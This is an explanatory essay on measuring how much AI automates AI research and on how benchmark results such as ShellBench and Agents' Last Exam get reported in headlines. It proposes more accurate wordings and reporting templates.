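Neither headline would show whether research was moving faster. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration. The company's internal capability index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. That 30% increase wasn't statistically significant, but it could be real, so the finding is better read as a lack of clear evidence than as proof that nothing had changed. The assessment also drew on interviews with 12 senior staff, who may be well placed to notice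 a bottleneck but not a 30% change in pace.

### A task list for AI research

Writing code is only part of AI research, and O*NET's tasks are too broad to show the rest. One of its 15 tasks for computer and information research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost everything they do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a list of more than sixty narrower tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. For example, one category lists monitoring training runs, maintaining hardware and keeping finished models available to users as separate tasks. Epoch split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times.

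Epoch's researchers rated each task by how much current AI automates it:

| Rating | AI's role |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Marginal, such as occasional lookups |
| 2 | Assists, while a person does most of the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates by doing large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Leads by completing most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
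| 5 | Works autonomously, with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic used this scale for its 26% figure, which its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced in September. Work at level 4 counted as "led" by Claude. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none at level 5. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, makes clear that this share includes the 26% and is separate from the "over 90%" figure for code. At least 64% of the work was therefore at level 3, where people still make the decisions and put the pieces together.

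The 26% counts only work that reached level 4, where Claude leads, so it doesn't measure how much of the research Claude did. If Claude did four fifths of the work at level 4 and half of the work at level 3, its total share would be more than 50%. Nor is the 26% the share of researchers Anthropic could do without, because a person supervises even the work that Claude leads. The rise from under 1% in February may also exaggerate the change, because work that moves from just below level 4 to just above it goes from not being counted to being counted in full.

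Anthropic's models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. If a researcher talked a colleague out of a bad idea, the records may not include that conversation, and the human share would look smaller as a result. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Researchers could check the ratings by scoring a random sample of the same work themselves, without seeing the models' scores.

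Epoch calls its ratings quite subjective and its task list a first attempt. Some tasks may disappear instead of being automated, because AI systems that can share results directly don't need to write memos for one another. AI might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

Any total based on Epoch's list depends on how Epoch divides the work, as with groups of tasks in a benchmark. If AI leads 15 of 60 tasks and Epoch splits five of those 15 into three tasks each, AI's share rises from 25% to 36%. Weighting tasks by working hours would prevent this, but the weights would have to change as AI changes how long each task takes. Ratings for single tasks don't have this problem. OpenAI has also used Epoch's categories to classify its agents' work. If both companies published ratings task by task, outsiders could compare how far each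 had automated the monitoring of training runs without agreeing on what counts as a quarter of AI research.

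## How should a partial result be worded?

Most people learn about a test result from a headline of about ten words. A headline that short can be accurate, but a small change of wording, such as writing "tasks" instead of "attempts", can turn the result into a claim that nobody tested.

### From ShellBench to a headline

UA.News reported the ShellBench results under the headline "AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts". Faisal's headline was that even the best agents fail four in ten everyday tasks, and another writer could have reported that agents handle about 60% of them. All three fit the same figure, the 62.5% of attempts in which GPT-6 Astra, the best of the twelve models, met every requirement.

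UA.News was right to write "attempts", because Astra passed some tasks on one attempt and failed them on another. "Four in ten tasks" would suggest that Astra can't do a fixed 40% of the tasks.

The term "AI agents" doesn't specify which models a failure rate covers. The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic failed just over a third of attempts, but Meta's best model failed 53%, and the average across every pairing of model and harness that Koc and colleagues tested was 56%.

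When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about naming sources and dealing with outdated information, Astra's pass rate rose to 74.7%, so about a third of its failed attempts had met every other criterion. Calling these attempts "failed" may make a reader think of a wrong booking or a missed appointment, the kind of error behind some of the other failures.

The word "everyday" also needs care. The tasks come from common kinds of request, but reviewers also considered each task's difficulty, and the agent typically had to work among nearly 200 files. Astra might fail far less often at a simpler task, such as setting a reminder. UA.News points out that the study didn't test the software of consumer assistants such as Meta's Muse, so their users may get different results.

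### "AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks"

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) tested agents on 152 projects that professionals had completed in their own work, such as programming a cutting machine or building a financial workbook. Programs mark most of the results and can give partial credit. Many tasks also have a precondition, and an attempt that fails it scores zero however good the rest is. For example, a cutting path fails if it would make the tool collide with something. The pass rate counts only tasks with full marks.

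The best system in the study, OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5.5 model, passed 24.0% of the tasks. That became the headline of PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. The benchmark has three groups of tasks, with a few tasks in more than one group, and the same system did very differently on each:

| Group | Tasks | Passed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
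| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam (the hardest) | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

The "three out of four" figure therefore depends on the mix of tasks. The system failed about six in ten tasks in the easiest group and every task in the hardest. "Real job tasks" is also broader than what Sun and colleagues tested. They wanted long projects and rejected small jobs, such as applying a colour filter to a video, although people do plenty of small jobs at work.

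The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) states in its headline that AI models "score below 25%", but the figure below 25% was the pass rate. In this benchmark, "score" means the average with partial credit, which was roughly 40% across all the tasks for the best system.

Companies can cause the same confusion. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists 59.3% for Agents' Last Exam without stating which measure it used. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, gives Astra a pass rate of 34.2%, so OpenAI's figure is presumably an average score that includes partial credit. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* labels its 26.3% as a pass rate. Comparing 59.3% with 26.3% would then mean comparing partial credit with finished tasks.

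The PYMNTS headline also went out of date within months. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon led in late November with a pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4%. Pass rates rose partly because the benchmark was cut from 152 public tasks to 122. Astra's rose from 34.2% to 42.6% only because of this cut, since both figures equal 52 passed tasks.

Some headlines give a judgment where they could give a number. For example, The Decoder titled its article on the AA-Briefcase benchmark *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Claude Fable 5 met every criterion for only 3% of the benchmark's tasks. The headline also doesn't convey the article's explanation that the stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that they could find only by combining several sources.

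More accurate headlines needn't be much longer:

| Headline | A more accurate version |
|---|---|
| AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts | Best AI model met every requirement in 62.5% of test attempts |
| AI agents fail 3 out of 4 real job tasks | Best AI agent fully completes a quarter of long professional projects |
| AI models score below 25% on job tasks | AI models fully complete under 25% of long professional projects |
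| New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work | Best AI model gets every detail right on 3% of office tasks |

### What the guidance asks for

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that averages hide too much. They asked researchers to break results down by kind of task and to publish the result for every test item, so that others could look for patterns. Aspen Digital's guide for journalists and policymakers shows why the breakdown matters, using the example of AI models that diagnose skin cancer. Many score highly on a standard collection of images, but popular models did significantly worse on darker skin when researchers separated the results by skin tone.

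Sun and colleagues did much of what Burnell and colleagues recommend. They published a chart of each system's score on each task, and average scores by industry for two leading models. The averages ranged from below 25% in education to between 55% and 85% in computational mathematics and agriculture. The two headlines included none of this, so publishing the details doesn't guarantee a good summary.

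Stanford HAI's advice to check a claim against the test behind it applies to summaries as well as benchmarks. PYMNTS presents the Berkeley result as a test of the prediction that agents will replace people in most knowledge jobs within one or two years. The prediction is about whole jobs in the future, but the benchmark tested mid-2026 agents on single projects. A low pass rate is evidence against the claim that agents can already do most of this work, but it can't show how much better they will be in a year.

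The most detailed guidance covers tests of dangerous capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts. Developers should state, among other things:

- which result would show that a model has the capability, and which would rule it out
- how many questions the test has and how testers marked the answers
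- which version of the model they tested, and which safeguards were on
- how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the result is
- how well people did on the same test
- what evidence would overturn the conclusion, and whether anyone disagreed with it

If a detail could help someone build a weapon, the developer can leave it out and have an independent body confirm that it has seen the detail. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion with a poor test.

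#### Do developers follow it?

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 criteria. Of these, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the companies. No company met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating concretely what would overturn the conclusion. The best-reported tests from OpenAI and Anthropic met about half of the criteria that applied to them, and Google DeepMind's met about a quarter.

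One of their examples shows how a missing detail can change the meaning of a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, using a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's makers used their harder version, in which the model must find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI mentioned the format but not how it might affect the comparison, so readers could conclude from the equal scores that there had been no progress.

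The three reports predate the standard, so the study shows how far practice was from it in spring 2025, not whether developers have followed it since. Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard, and some of their judgments were subjective, though they asked the companies to point out mistakes. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, and other companies' reports would probably have done worse. OpenAI's later report on GPT-6 Astra did give thresholds for its biology tests, which meets part of the standard.

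### A template and a worked example

Much of this guidance fits into seven items. Here they are for GPT-6 Astra's result on ShellBench:

| Item | GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench |
|---|---|
| Task population | 100 computer tasks written from common requests to AI assistants |
| Success criterion | The attempt meets every requirement, including those on safety |
| Conditions | Five harnesses and three effort levels, in November 2026 |
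| Rate and uncertainty | 62.5% of attempts, give or take about 8 points for other tasks of this kind |
| Spread | From 55.4% in Claude Code to 65.3% in Pi; all three attempts passed about half the time, and none passed a quarter of the time |
| What failures had in common | About a third were only over naming sources or dealing with outdated information |
| Claim not supported | That Astra can do 62.5% of what people ask of an assistant |

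The 8-point margin doesn't cover marking errors. People checked a sample of the AI judge's decisions on single criteria and agreed with 186 of its 198 passes and 64 of its 80 fails. The effect of these errors on the 62.5% is unknown, because they went in both directions and Koc and colleagues didn't have people mark whole attempts.

Written out, the table becomes a short paragraph:

> In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra met every requirement in 62.5% of attempts at 100 everyday test tasks, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The rate ranged from 55% to 65% depending on the harness. Astra passed all three attempts on about half the tasks and none on a quarter. In about a third of its failures, it missed only requirements to name sources or deal with outdated information. The test doesn't measure what share of people's own requests Astra would get right.

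A writer who needs a single sentence has to drop most of this, and each cut takes something from a particular reader:

| Cut | What a reader can no longer tell |
|---|---|
| Range across harnesses | That Astra did 7 points worse than its average in Claude Code |
| Repeated attempts | Whether trying again is likely to help |
| Causes of failure | Whether the failures would matter for their own purposes |
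| Margin | That a lead of 0.6 points over Claude Fable 5.2 may mean very little |
| Claim not supported | That the test tasks may differ from their own requests |

A short summary could be "GPT-6 Astra met every requirement in 62.5% of attempts at 100 everyday test tasks." This leaves out a lot, but it is true. The test doesn't support the shorter version, "GPT-6 Astra can do about 60% of everyday tasks". That version omits the strict criterion, replaces a share of attempts with a share of tasks, and extends the result from 100 test tasks to everyday tasks in general. If space is short, it is better to drop whole facts than to loosen the words that define the percentage.

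### Do readers need one number?

The 14-word sentence about Astra gives only one result, and its qualifications ("met every requirement", "attempts" and "test tasks") are hard to skip because they are part of the claim. It therefore works even if, as an editor might object, readers want one number and skip long qualifications. The coverage of Agents' Last Exam suggests they do, since Sun and colleagues published plenty of detail and the headlines used one figure. With a bare number, readers fill in the rest themselves, as when they take an eight-hour time horizon to mean eight hours of a professional's work.

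A single score is adequate for following progress on an unchanged benchmark, or for comparing systems under the same conditions when the score measures what the reader cares about. It is often a poor basis for choosing a product. These ShellBench results include two things that the pass rate alone doesn't show:

| Model | Pass rate | Attempts that broke a safety requirement | Estimated cost per attempt |
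|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% | $1.10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 9.7% | $0.19 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 20.6% | $0.46 |

Somebody who saw only the pass rates would choose Astra. Over 100 attempts, Astra would cost about $91 more than Sol and complete about one more. Gemini 4 Carbon's pass rate is less than four points below Astra's, but it broke a safety requirement more than twice as often. Some of that difference comes from runs in which it left no files, which also count as breaking the safety requirements.

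A short profile like this suits someone deciding whether and how to use a system, and the right figures depend on that decision. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks on Apple computers. The best setup solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 58.6% all four times. The second figure matters more for an agent that runs overnight unsupervised.

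The article also reports that an agent in the OpenClaw harness solved 89.4% of the tasks for which the harness had ready-made instructions. On tasks without such instructions, OpenClaw lost its advantage over a plain agent that worked from screenshots. For a user with an unusual task, that loss matters more than either of the other two figures. A general reader will probably take in at most three or four numbers, so a profile still leaves things out.

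### Yes, no and partly

A label such as "yes" or "no" is adequate when there is one decision to make and the reader can see the rule used to choose the label. Suppose a buyer needs a certain pass rate on tasks like those in ShellBench. A reasonable rule is to answer "yes" if the whole margin of error is above that rate, "no" if it is all below, and "unclear" otherwise. Astra's margin runs from about 54% to 71%, so the answer is "yes" if the buyer needs 50%, "unclear" at 60% and "no" at 80%.

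"Unclear" describes the evidence, while "partly" describes the system. A label that uses "partly" for both hides whether more testing would help.

Without a rule for when to use it, "partly" fits almost any result. On ShellBench it would apply to both Astra, at 62.5%, and the weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, at 18.8%. Sun and colleagues describe their Near-Term group as work that leading agents "can partially complete", with top pass rates close to 40%. That phrase could mean that agents finish some of the projects or that they complete part of each one. Both meanings are true here, but each would be useful to different people.

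The remedy is to replace "partly" with a description of what happens. If an agent "can partly prepare expense claims", the finding behind the claim could be any of these:

| What is partial | A clearer description |
|---|---|
| Reliability | It prepares a correct claim about six times in ten |
| Coverage | It can process printed receipts but not photographed ones |
| Progress | It collects and matches the receipts but doesn't submit the claim |
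| Quality | It submits claims that usually need correcting |
| Help | It prepares a correct claim if somebody checks the matches first |
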